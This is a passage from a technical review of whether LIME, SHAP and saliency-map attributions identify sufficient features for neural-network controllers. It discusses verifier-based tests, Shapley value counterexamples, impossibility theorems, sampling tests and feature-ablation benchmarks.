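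| Smallest set: one large query | 405 | 14 | 29.8% | 2,228 | 6 | 27.1% |
| Smallest set: separate, then joined | 4 | 35 | 98.3% | 77 | 17 | 100% |
| Smallest set: incremental | 1,396 | 7 | 17.9% | 637 | 6 | 28.8% |
| Smallest set: reverse enumeration | 39 | 7 | 99.7% | 267 | 5 | 96.8% |

In the rows for separate explanations, the sets are minimal or smallest for each step but usually not for the whole run. The times cover only the runs that a method solved, so the large query's average of 405 seconds for smallest sets in GridWorld leaves out the 70% of runs on which it timed out.

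Reverse enumeration is the best choice for finding smallest sets. It solved nearly all the runs in both tasks, while the large query and the incremental search solved fewer than a third. For minimal sets, the incremental search was about 300 times faster than the large query in GridWorld but only slightly faster in TurtleBot, where the networks are bigger and the readings are continuous.

Joining separate explanations took little time but gave much larger sets. In GridWorld, the joined sets had about five times as many elements as those from reverse enumeration. The difference shows how much of a run's information carries over from one step to the next. An 8-step TurtleBot run of turns has 72 elements, but each turn after the first state adds only one new lidar reading, so at most 16 of the values can vary independently. In one 8-step GridWorld run, four location readings at step 1 and one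 sensor reading at step 6, out of 64 elements, were enough to force the entire path.

In GridWorld, the sets from the large query averaged 14 elements and reached 32, while reverse enumeration never returned a set of more than 16 and left only about three runs unsolved. Two methods that find smallest sets should return sets of the same size on any run that both solve, so these results are hard to reconcile. Using the literal definition for the large query would not explain the difference, because that definition is easier to satisfy and would make the query's sets smaller.

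At least one of the large query's minimal sets is also wrong. It had 112 elements, which is every feature in a 14-step run, and it can't be minimal because the target never moves, so its coordinates at steps 2 to 14 follow from those at step 1. Perhaps the tool kept features whenever the verifier failed to settle a query, which would make the sets too large, or perhaps reverse enumeration missed some contrastive sets, which would make the sets it produced too small. The TurtleBot sizes agree much better, with 5 or 6 elements for every method that takes the transitions into account.

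This uncertainty matters for judging LIME and SHAP because Bassan and colleagues used the sizes from reverse enumeration as the budget. If a budget was smaller than every sufficient set, no ranking could have passed.

The experiments also leave out much of what robots do. For TurtleBot, Bassan and colleagues used only runs in which every action, except perhaps the last, was a turn. A turn is easy to describe formally because it shifts the lidar readings by one position. When the robot drives forward, the new readings depend on the shape of the room, so a precise transition relation would need a map. A looser relation would allow many impossible sequences, which would make the sufficient sets larger.

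### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Verifiers have improved since 2023, and their standard format for queries, VNN-LIB, now suits runs better. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that version 2.0 of the format can describe several applications of the same network, which the large query requires. With version 1.0, users had to build the copied network themselves.

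Support for the new features is still uneven. Four benchmarks in the competition were available only in the new format. Each had 50 queries, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds per query. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved all 200 queries, but at most five of the 13 tools solved any queries in any one benchmark.

In the main part of the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 queries (94%), mostly with time limits under ten minutes. Vibecheck came second with 92%. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

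Three benchmarks are especially relevant to controllers.

- ACAS Xu networks advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid collisions. They have 5 inputs, 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Some of these queries took days when researchers first posed them. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within about two minutes each.
- The cersyve benchmark asks whether a safety property holds everywhere in a bounded state space, for control tasks with 2 to 6 state variables. Each network already includes the controller and the system's dynamics. Three tools solved all 12 queries.
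- The LSNC-ReLU benchmark concerns the stability of a simulated quadrotor, with 6 inputs. Two tools solved all 80 queries, and no other tool solved more than nine.

The TurtleBot policy has about 1,500 parameters, so eight copies have about 12,000, close to one ACAS Xu network. This suggests that current verifiers could settle many of the large queries that took too long in 2023. But the eight copies together have 72 inputs, compared with 5 for an ACAS Xu network, and most of them can vary freely in a sufficiency test. The closest comparison in the competition is a set of 100 artificial networks that encode logic puzzles, with up to 100 inputs that can each take any value from 0 to 1. Four tools solved all of them, although these networks have only one hidden layer.

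The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how hard a query is to solve. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 queries on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of those queries allowed only one pixel to change. On two image transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, it solved 61.5% of 200 queries, even though each pixel could change by only 1/255 of its range. A policy that uses camera images would need a much harder test, in which most of the pixels could take any value.

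A pass also requires more trust in the verifier than a fail does. If an attribution fails, the verifier returns a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the policy on it. If it passes, the user usually has to trust the tool that no counterexample exists. In the main part of the competition, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one, and Vibecheck and PyRAT gave none. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs for passes as a long-term goal. Until tools provide them, it is sensible to check each pass with a second verifier.

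Rounding can affect the result when two actions have almost equal scores. A verifier may find an input that changes the action in its own calculation but not when the policy runs on ordinary software. For this reason, the 2026 competition recalculated the outputs for every counterexample and put those that missed the condition by up to $10^{-4}$ in a separate category. A test of a controller should also recalculate the outputs and report near-ties separately.

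These tests are still far from working on language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tried to certify that GPT-2, a model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, keeps its prediction for the next token when its input changes slightly. It certified 20 of 50 samples for changes of at most 0.002. These certificates are not full proofs, because the method multiplies its error bounds by a safety factor of 2, which was chosen because random sampling found no violations at that value. A sufficiency test would have to let whole words change freely, and a test of a whole run would have to repeat this for every token the model generates.

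## How LIME and SHAP did in the multi-step test, and why they fail it

In an appendix to their 2023 study, Bassan and colleagues applied the whole-run test to LIME and SHAP, using the 931 GridWorld runs and 647 TurtleBot runs from their comparison of search methods. For each run, reverse enumeration had already produced a list of contrastive sets and a smallest sufficient set. LIME and SHAP could each select as many features as the smallest sufficient set contained. An attribution passed if its features included at least one from every contrastive set on the list. The table gives the percentage that passed, by number of steps.

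| Steps | LIME, GridWorld | LIME, TurtleBot | SHAP, GridWorld | SHAP, TurtleBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 20.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each task had 100 original runs of at least six steps. The beginnings of these runs also count as runs, so there are 100 runs at each length up to six. The last row covers 331 GridWorld runs and 47 TurtleBot runs. The figures of 2.1% and 1.1% imply slightly fewer than 100 runs, presumably because reverse enumeration timed out on the others. For runs longer than one step, only 11 of about 2,700 attributions passed, and none passed for runs of six or more steps.

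A difference of one or two percentage points in this table is one or two runs. Even if the runs were independent, zero passes in 100 would be compatible with a true pass rate of up to about 3%. They are not fully independent, because the 100 original GridWorld runs came from only ten agents and each longer run contains the shorter ones. At one step, LIME clearly did better than SHAP in GridWorld, but the two were about equal in TurtleBot.

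### The fall after the first step

Bassan and colleagues conclude that the attributions become drastically less correct as runs get longer. A two-step run is harder to pass than a one-step run even if the attributions are equally good at both steps, because the chosen features have to guarantee both actions. The table therefore doesn't show that LIME and SHAP explain later steps worse than earlier ones.

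A rough calculation suggests that having to get two steps right explains most, but not all, of the fall from about 60 passes at one step to 3 at two steps. If each step passed independently at its one-step rate, LIME's 15% in GridWorld would become 0.15², or about 2%. Squaring the other three rates as well gives an expected total of about 12 passes at two steps. The expected number should be higher still, because neighbouring states are similar, so an attribution that passes at one step should be more likely to pass at the next.

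The budget probably explains much of the rest. In GridWorld, every smallest set had at least five elements, even for a single step, so the one-step budget was at least five of the eight features. But the budget averaged only seven elements over runs of all lengths. Seven is 22% of the elements in a four-step run and 11% of those in an eight-step run.

The budget grows so slowly because a smallest set for a run relies on carry-over, which LIME and SHAP leave out when they score one state at a time.

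Even a perfect explanation of each step could fail this test. Joining the smallest sufficient sets for the separate GridWorld steps always gives a sufficient set, but these joined sets were on average about five times over budget. Cutting them down to seven elements requires knowing which values follow from earlier ones. Failures in the multi-step test could therefore come from choosing the wrong features at a step or from choosing the same information repeatedly, and the pass rates in the table don't distinguish between the two.

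### What a random choice would score

Bassan and colleagues did not report how often randomly chosen features would pass, but we can estimate this for a single step in GridWorld. There are 56 ways to choose five features from eight, so if exactly one of these sets is sufficient, a random choice passes 1.8% of the time. If exactly one set of the given size is sufficient, the rate is 3.6% for six features and 12.5% for seven.

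SHAP's 2% in GridWorld is therefore no better than chance. LIME's 15% is better than chance unless most of the budgets were seven. In TurtleBot, LIME's 20% and SHAP's 23% are both far better than chance. With nine features and a budget between two and seven, a random choice would find a single sufficient set at most 2.8% of the time. These chance rates would be higher if a state had several sufficient sets of the smallest size.

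The chance of passing the test by random choice falls quickly as runs get longer. There are 4,368 ways to choose five elements from a two-step GridWorld run, and 201,376 ways to choose five from the 32 elements of a four-step run. A run often has several smallest sets, which raises the chance, since a constant coordinate that matters only for the second action can be fixed at either step. Still, the few multi-step passes are probably more than random choices would have produced. The scores seem to contain some information about what fixes a run, but far too little to rely on the few highest-scoring elements.

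The budget also allows no mistakes. An attribution that ranks four of the five necessary features in its top five and the other sixth fails, just as one with five useless features does. Even random choices do much better with a larger budget. Ten random elements out of 32 are 252 times as likely as five to include a particular set of five. Without results for larger budgets, nobody can tell whether LIME and SHAP narrowly missed or would have needed nearly every feature. Finding the smallest budget at which each ranking passes would take little extra computation, because the lists of contrastive sets already exist.

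If reverse enumeration misses a contrastive set, the budget may be too small for any truly sufficient set. The test could still be passed, because Bassan and colleagues checked the attributions against the same incomplete list of contrastive sets, and some choice of the allowed size always hits everything on it. A missed contrastive set would let some attributions pass that should have failed, so the true pass rates at these budgets could be lower but not higher.

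### Details that could change the numbers

LIME and SHAP normally produce a separate ranking for each step, and the appendix does not explain how these rankings were combined into one selection for the run. One option is to put all the scores in a single list and take the highest. Another is to take as many features from each step as the smallest sufficient set contains at that step.

The choice between these two options can decide the result. In the two-step example, a single list puts the same switch first and second, and the attribution fails. The second option takes the top two features from step 1 and none from step 2, because that is how the smallest set is divided. This gives the switch and one of two tied sensors, so the attribution passes if the tie is broken in favour of $x_2$. The second option is an easier test because it uses the smallest set to show which steps matter. Bassan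 and colleagues published their code and benchmarks in July 2023, so anyone repeating the comparison can check there which rule they used.

The appendix also doesn't specify SHAP's background data or whether the ranking used signed or absolute scores. In GridWorld, background data from a single run would give the target's coordinates scores of zero, even in states where every sufficient set needs them. That might explain why SHAP did so much worse than LIME in GridWorld but not in TurtleBot. Sampling noise is a less likely explanation, because SHAP's default settings cover every coalition of eight or nine features.

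No replication seems to have been published, so the multi-step pass rates come from a single comparison, which used small networks and two navigation tasks. *STACHE* (2025), a later method for agents in discrete environments, also computes exact explanations, but of a different kind. It finds connected regions of states in which the agent's action stays the same.

### An irrelevant feature with the highest score

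Better settings might raise the pass rates, but even exact Shapley values can rank the wrong features first. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, show this with a model small enough to check by hand. It has four features, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only if $x_1 = 0$ and exactly one of $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ is 1. It works like an alarm that sounds only if its mute switch, $x_1$, is off and exactly one of its three sensors fires.

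For the input (0,0,0,0), the alarm is unmuted, no sensor is firing, and the alarm is silent. The three sensor readings guarantee silence whether or not the alarm is muted, and changing any one of them would set off the alarm, so the only minimal sufficient set is {$x_2, x_3, x_4$}. Marques-Silva and Huang call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set and irrelevant otherwise, so the mute switch is irrelevant to this decision.

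The table shows how the switch still gets a high score. All 16 inputs count equally, and the output is 1 when the alarm sounds.

| Sensors already known | Chance of alarm before learning $x_1 = 0$ | Chance after | Gain | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 | 1/4 |
| One | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The weighted sum is 11/64, or about 0.17, and each sensor gets −23/192, or about −0.12, so the irrelevant switch has the largest absolute score. As long as at least one sensor is unknown, learning that the alarm is unmuted doubles the chance that it sounds. Once all three sensors are known, the switch makes no difference, but that case has only a quarter of the weight. With a budget of three, the top features by absolute score are the switch and two sensors. This set fails because the third sensor could still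 set off the alarm.

If we score the actual decision, silence, all the signs flip. The sensors then have positive scores and the switch a negative one, so the top three features by signed score pass the test. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this use of the signs because the switch neither causes the silence nor could end it in this state. They also found cases in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one with the same sign, and ranking by signed score doesn't reliably fix those.

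They found these cases by checking all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features on all 16 inputs, a total of 1,048,544 decisions. A function counts in the second column if the problem occurs for at least one of its inputs. The last column is calculated from their counts, and its values are upper limits where one decision can contribute several cases.

| Problem with the exact Shapley values | Functions affected | Decisions affected |
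|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | at most 10.0% |
| The same, and both scores have the same sign | 11.7% | at most 1.1% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9% | at most 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the highest score of all | 1.9% | 0.16% |

Marques-Silva and Huang emphasise the share of functions, and conclude that using Shapley values for explanation is "fundamentally flawed". The share of decisions is much smaller. Neither figure is a good estimate for trained models, because the count gives the same weight to every possible function, including many that nobody would want to train. The count does prove, with no sampling error, that the problem exists and isn't confined to one contrived example.

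*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) later extended the result, proving that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) respond to the objection that only Boolean classifiers are affected by giving examples with non-Boolean features or more than two classes. They also show that an adversarial example that changes as few features as possible never changes an irrelevant one. This supports their use of relevance as a standard, although it follows closely from the definition, because the smallest group of changes that alters the output is a minimal contrastive set, and every feature in such a set is relevant.

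*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) used both exact Shapley values and the SHAP tool to compare relevant and irrelevant features on datasets. The results varied by dataset. On parity5+5, for example, exact values did better because most features were relevant and the only irrelevant one scored below several of them. Marques-Silva and Huang add that their experiments suggest little or no correlation between exact values and SHAP's output. If that also holds for controllers, a SHAP ranking can fail because it differs from the exact ranking or because the exact ranking is wrong for this purpose.

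### Corrected scores

Shapley's formula needs a value $v(S)$ for each coalition, and these examples are an argument against the usual choice, an average output, rather than against the formula itself. *The Explanation Game* (2025) criticises that choice and proposes a new definition of SHAP scores that keeps the Shapley value. It describes how to construct models in which the only features with any influence get a score of zero, by choosing suitable outputs for other inputs. Those outputs enter the average even though they have nothing to do with the decision. When an agent chooses from a list of actions, scoring the probability of the chosen action prevents anyone from changing the average by renumbering the other actions, but it doesn't help with the alarm, whose only outputs are 0 and 1.

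A simple correction is to set $v(S) = 1$ if $S$ is sufficient and $v(S) = 0$ otherwise. An irrelevant feature then always scores zero, because adding it to an insufficient set can't make the set sufficient. Every relevant feature gets a positive score, because it completes at least one minimal sufficient set. In the alarm example, the switch gets 0 and each sensor gets 1/3. This takes more computation, because finding $v(S)$ for a neural network now requires a verifier query instead of an average over samples.

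Researchers have proposed several other replacements, including some that use power indices, which measure a voter's influence over the result of a vote (*Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, 2025). The critics have also shifted from refuting Shapley values to repairing them. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) still describes the standard use of Shapley values as provably lacking in rigour, but Marques-Silva's July 2026 talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, is subtitled "From SHAP to nuSHAP".

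However, a corrected score can still fail the sufficiency test. For example, suppose a policy with five binary features chooses GO if A and B are both 1, or if C is 1 and at least one of D and E is 1. When all five are 1, the smallest sufficient sets are {A, B}, {C, D} and {C, E}. The table shows the exact Shapley values for GO, first with the usual average over equally likely inputs and then with the corrected $v$.

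| Value of a coalition | C | A and B, each | D and E, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 1 if sufficient, otherwise 0 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Both versions rank C first and A and B joint second, so with a budget of two they select C and either A or B. Neither pair is sufficient, because the policy stops if the other three features are 0. All five features are relevant, so irrelevant features did not cause the failure. C is the most important feature on its own, but it needs D or E, which have the lowest scores.

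This problem affects any method that scores features individually and then takes the top few, because sufficiency depends on how features combine. It can only get worse in a run, where many elements are copies of one another and the most useful second element depends on which one was picked first. A better score can therefore help order the search for a sufficient set, but it can't replace checking that the set is sufficient.

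### The impossibility theorems

Some users may only want to know whether a small change in one sensor reading would affect the output, not whether a set of features is sufficient. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP scores can be uninformative even about this.

With a single feature, the score is the model's output for the actual input minus its average output over the background data. Suppose the input is 0.1 and the background values are spread evenly between −1 and 1. A model that always outputs 0 gets a score of 0. Another model outputs 0 between −0.1 and 0.3 and falls on both sides of that range with a slope of about 3.1, so its average output is −1 and its score is 1. Both models are flat around 0.1, so small changes to the input don't affect their outputs. A model that rises steadily around 0.1 can also get a score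 of 0, if its average output equals its output at 0.1.

The theorem generalises this. A user has to decide between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near the input, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls with it", and sees only the attribution. Let specificity be the worst-case probability of recognising the first behaviour correctly, and sensitivity the same for the second. Then for any rule the user might apply,

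$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Someone who ignores the attribution and flips a coin gets 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit. The proof constructs one model for each behaviour and adjusts both models far from the input until their scores are identical, so no rule based on the score can tell them apart.

Three conditions have to hold.

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Complete is another name for the efficiency property of Shapley values, that the scores add up to the right total. Linear means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties. The theorems do not cover LIME.
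- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and the background data include values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same result for discrete features with more than a few values.
- The possible models include functions with either behaviour near the input and simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size can represent such functions.

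The result may not apply when the user knows more about the model. If the model is linear, for instance, SHAP identifies each feature's effect correctly. The theorem also covers only the worst case, so it doesn't show how often SHAP misleads people about networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues give one average-case result, for models of the form $ax^n - x$ with a random coefficient $a$. Under their conditions, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the model's slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

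They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks and 20 test inputs for each. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to find its true effect, then tested whether the attributions could predict if raising the feature helped more than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all cases. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but all the methods were close to random on images. LIME's better tabular results fit its lead over SHAP in GridWorld, but not the TurtleBot results. The LIME in these experiments drew nearby values from a bell curve instead of using the default bins.

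The theorems do not directly explain the multi-step pass rates. They concern small changes in one feature while the others stay fixed, whereas a sufficiency test lets all the unselected features vary over their whole range at once. The second condition also fails when the question is about a feature's whole range, because no background values lie outside that range. SHAP fails in both settings because its scores depend on an average over distant inputs. That average can hide a feature that the action is sensitive to, and a sufficient set must include any feature that can change the action by itself.

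Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. Suppose a feature counts as sensitive if a 5% change in it moves the output by more than 1%, and suppose the output can never change faster than the feature. By their formula, five random queries detect a sensitive feature with 92% probability and never wrongly flag an insensitive one. For ten features that can change together, the same approach takes about 20,000 queries, and this number grows exponentially as features are added.

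### Whether attributions promise sufficiency

Defenders of LIME and SHAP can fairly object that neither method is supposed to return a sufficient set. LIME approximates the model around one input, and SHAP divides up the difference between an output and the average output. By that standard, the alarm's mute switch deserves its score, because being unmuted makes an alarm more likely compared with the average input. A user who wonders why the alarm stayed silent may also want to know that the switch was not the reason. The score is consistent with the Shapley axioms too. The dummy property requires a score of zero only if a feature affects no coalition's value, and the switch affects the value of most coalitions.

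This defence works for someone who reads the scores as averages, but some advocates have claimed more. Strumbelj and Kononenko wrote in 2010 that the axioms ensure that "any effect the features might have" on the output shows up in the contributions (quoted by Marques-Silva and Huang). The count of four-feature functions contradicts this, because relevant features sometimes score exactly zero when their positive and negative contributions cancel out.

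Users also draw conclusions that averages can't support. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning the criteria "had no effect" on the trial's measure of patient survival. That is a claim about what would happen if someone dropped the criteria. An engineer would make the same mistake by disconnecting a robot's sensor because its score was low.

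Another such conclusion is a rule of the form "if these readings occur, the agent takes this action". *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) uses LIME to explain individual decisions and represents part of an agent's policy with mined rules. Rules are attractive for this because people can read them and use them in automated reasoning. But a rule without exceptions implies that its conditions are sufficient for the action. Building one from an attribution's top-scored features therefore assumes that those features are sufficient, and the features LIME and SHAP scored highest were not sufficient in at least 77% of the single-step tests and nearly all of the longer ones.

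## Testing attributions for controllers too large to verify

Verifiers can't yet determine whether a few pixels force the action of an agent that plays from images. Other controllers are available only as software that a tester can run but not inspect. In both cases, the tester can change the inputs and record what the controller does. This can prove that a set of top-scored features isn't enough to force the action, but in practice it can't prove that the set is enough, because there are too many inputs to try.

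### Random search for counterexamples

The simplest test of a single decision has four steps.

1. Fix the top $k$ features at their actual values.
2. Draw random values for all the other features.
3. Run the policy on the result.
4. Repeat this $n$ times and count how often the action changes.

A single draw that changes the action is a counterexample, as conclusive as one from a verifier. Finding no such draw is weaker evidence. If a random draw changes the action with probability $p$, then $n$ independent draws all leave it unchanged with probability $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 1\%$ and $n = 300$, this is $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$. So after 300 draws without a change, the tester can say with 95% confidence that $p$ is below about 1%.

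Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, prove a bound of this form. To rule out a failure rate above $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$, the tester needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

draws without a failure, which is 299 for the numbers above. The size of the network and the number of features don't appear in the formula, so the test works for controllers of any size.

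But the bound applies only to the distribution the draws came from. Suppose 20 on-off sensors are free to vary, and the action changes only if 15 particular ones all read 0. If each sensor independently reads 0 half the time, this happens on average once in 32,768 draws, and 300 draws have less than a 1% chance of including such a case. The fixed features would almost always pass the test, although a power failure that sets all the sensors to 0 would change the action.

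If some draws do change the action, the set is not sufficient, but the tester can still estimate how often it fails. *Finite-Step Invariant Sets for Hybrid Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026) uses the binomial distribution to turn the number of failures into an upper limit on the failure rate. For three changes in 300 draws, the 95% limit is about 2.6%. The limit is guaranteed only if the tester chose the set independently of those draws, so a tester who adjusts the selected features after seeing which draws failed needs new ones.

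Finding the smallest passing budget also takes more care than it does with a verifier, because adding a feature to an insufficient set can raise its failure rate. At step 2 of the two-step example, fixing only the switch $x_1$ leaves a 25% chance of STOP. Also fixing the sensor $x_2$ at its actual value of 0 raises that chance to 50%. A tester who accepts a small failure rate therefore can't rely on binary search and may have to try every size.

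Each extra size tested gives a bad set another chance to pass by luck. *Constraint-Anchored Attribution* (2026) goes through an attribution's ranking in this way and corrects for the repeated tests by dividing $\delta$ by the number of sizes it may try. With 27 sizes, the same correction raises the 299 draws above to 627 per size, a modest increase. The paper's method draws its inputs from a normal distribution around the actual input, so its guarantee barely covers distant inputs.

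A 1% failure rate per decision can mean a high failure rate per run. If each action had an independent 1% chance of changing, 63% of 100-step runs would contain at least one change. A better test samples whole runs. Each run starts from a random state that matches the features fixed at step 1, and a simulator produces the later states. The tester discards a run as soon as it disagrees with a feature fixed at a later step. Any changed action in a run that still matches is a counterexample.

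In the two-step example, the top two elements were the same switch at both steps. If the sensor readings are random, 3/8 of the runs that match these two elements contain a STOP, so ten draws from those runs would expose the failure 99% of the time. But if the set includes continuous readings from later steps, hardly any simulated runs will match them exactly, and the tester would have to discard nearly all of them.

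### Hiding one feature for whole episodes

Researchers more often measure the agent's performance. The usual procedure, described in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is to remove the features or states that an explanation marks as critical and see how far performance falls. Removing the others should make little difference.

Engelhardt and colleagues did this with SHAP on the six control tasks from their background-data experiment. They calculated each feature's importance by averaging its absolute SHAP values over 1,000 states, dividing the average for each motor command by that command's spread, and then averaging over the commands. They then ran the trained agent for 100 episodes with one feature at a time replaced by its mean, and compared the resulting return with that feature's importance.

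| Task | Features | Correlation between importance and return | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | −0.909 | 83% |
| LunarLander | 8 | −0.829 | 69% |
| Walker2d | 17 | −0.687 | 47% |
| Ant | 27 | −0.557 | 31% |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | −0.530 | 28% |
| Hopper | 11 | −0.036 | 0.1% |

A negative correlation means that hiding a higher-scored feature tends to lower performance more. SHAP did well on the two tasks with the fewest features. The larger tasks still showed a trend, but hiding some low-scored features hurt performance more than hiding high-scored ones. Each correlation uses only one data point per feature, so the exact order of the tasks by correlation means little.

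The agent for Hopper, a one-legged robot, failed almost equally badly whichever feature was missing, so there was almost no variation in its returns for SHAP to predict. Engelhardt and colleagues watched episodes from all the tasks in which hiding a low-scored feature badly hurt performance, and saw the robot fall over or enter a state that ended the episode early. The mismatch may arise because SHAP importance averages a feature's influence over many states, while one bad correction is enough to make a robot fall. They also suspect that interactions between features contribute.

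To find out whether the Hopper task requires every feature, they trained new agents from scratch, each with one feature set to zero. Most of these agents earned around 3,000 or more, compared with 3,660 for the original agent. Only the agents missing the torso angle, the thigh angle or the foot's angular speed earned well below that. So the original agent depended on features that another agent could largely do without. These results don't test the original agent's SHAP scores, because the retrained agents have different policies.

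Engelhardt and colleagues also warn against removing features one after another. Hiding several features that each had little effect alone often destroyed the agent's performance. This can happen in state (1,1,1) of the two-step example, where losing one of the two sensors is harmless but losing both makes the policy stop. Hiding one feature at a time can reveal contrastive sets with one element, but not this pair.

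Blinding and SHAP can also agree when both are wrong. The switch $x_1$ had a SHAP score of zero when it was on in all the background data. Its mean is then 1, so replacing it with the mean also changes nothing. A tester can avoid this by also trying values that the recordings don't contain.

Average returns can also hide differences between episodes. When the Swimmer agent couldn't observe the angle of its front tip, some episodes went very well and others came to a standstill. The rear joint has to move to the side opposite the tip. The agent still observes the tip's angular speed, but that is zero at both ends of the swing, so it has to guess which side the tip is on. The average return describes neither kind of episode, so it is better to plot all the returns.

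### Deletion and insertion on images

For agents that play from images, an attribution is usually a saliency map, which gives every pixel a score. A deletion test covers the highest-scored pixels first and records how quickly the output falls. An insertion test starts from a fully covered image and uncovers the highest-scored pixels first. A keep-only test shows the agent just the selected part of the image. Sarpong and Commey note that these and other measures of faithfulness are not equivalent, and that the keep-only measure is often called "sufficiency". It is much weaker than sufficiency as defined here, because it tries only one replacement for the missing features.

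If deleting some features changes the action, those features form a contrastive set, so by the hitting-set rule every sufficient set must include at least one of them. The deleted features may not be sufficient themselves, as the switch $x_1$ in the two-step example shows. In state (1,1,1), a keep-only test of $x_1$ fails if the sensors are filled in with 0 and passes if they are filled in with 1. The failure proves that $x_1$ is not sufficient, while the pass covers only one of the combinations that a verifier would check.

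*Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) compares five ways of making saliency maps for agents that play Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders. It does not include SHAP.

- Occlusion Sensitivity covers one small patch at a time and records the change in output.
- Noise Sensitivity blurs one small circle at a time.
- SARFA also changes small areas, but concentrates on effects that are specific to the chosen action.
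- RISE averages the output over many random masks.
- LIME blacks out random combinations of image regions. Huber and colleagues tested it with three ways of drawing the regions.

They used insertion because they considered deletion too similar to how the methods make their maps. For each of 1,000 states per game, they uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the image, and recorded the agent's output at each step. A larger area under the resulting curve means the top-scored pixels restored the output sooner.

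These agents output a q-value for each action, which is an estimate of the reward after taking it. A q-value can be high because the action is good or because the whole situation is good. Huber and colleagues therefore measured both the q-value of the chosen action and its advantage, which is that q-value minus the average over all actions. They also covered the image in two ways, with black pixels and with random pixel values. The table gives the results for Pac-Man, including a baseline of maps with random scores.

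| Method, and how it covers pixels | q-value, black cover | q-value, random cover | Advantage, black cover | Advantage, random cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blur | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Noise Sensitivity, blur | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
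| RISE, random masks | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| LIME (SLIC regions), black | 2.47 | 0.62 | 0.67 | −0.36 |
| Random scores | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

The ranking depends heavily on how the test covers pixels. Occlusion with black patches was the best method for q-values when the test also used black, and worse than random scores when it didn't. Changing the method's patches to grey reversed this.

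LIME shows the same pattern across all four games. Its three versions beat random scores in all 24 comparisons with a black cover, but in only 8 of 24 with a random cover. Some of the losses were too small to matter. LIME blacks out regions to compute its scores, so a good result with a black cover partly shows that the test and the method change the image in the same way.

The best method also depends on which output is being explained. SARFA was generally best for the advantage and Occlusion for the q-value, while LIME did best in Breakout on most measures. In the Pac-Man maps that Huber and colleagues looked at, SARFA never highlighted the displayed score, while the other methods often did. The score helps to predict future reward, but the rules don't require a player to know it to choose a move. The advantage is the more relevant output for someone who wants to know what determines the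 action.

No method did well on all the insertion measures, even after a search through 4,918 combinations of settings for ones that did well on those same measures. A tester should therefore use at least two kinds of cover, including one that the attribution method didn't use, and always include random scores for comparison.

Huber and colleagues also ran sanity checks, which require access to the network's weights. They replaced the weights with random values one layer at a time, starting at the output, and measured how much the maps changed. A map that barely changes can't reflect what the agent learned, though a method that passes these checks can still rank the wrong pixels first. Noise Sensitivity did badly when they randomised the output layer, because it measures changes in all the actions at once. Scoring only the chosen action largely fixed this. LIME's maps changed clearly on two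 of three similarity measures. The third stayed high, probably because it detects edges and LIME's regions have the same edges whatever the weights are.

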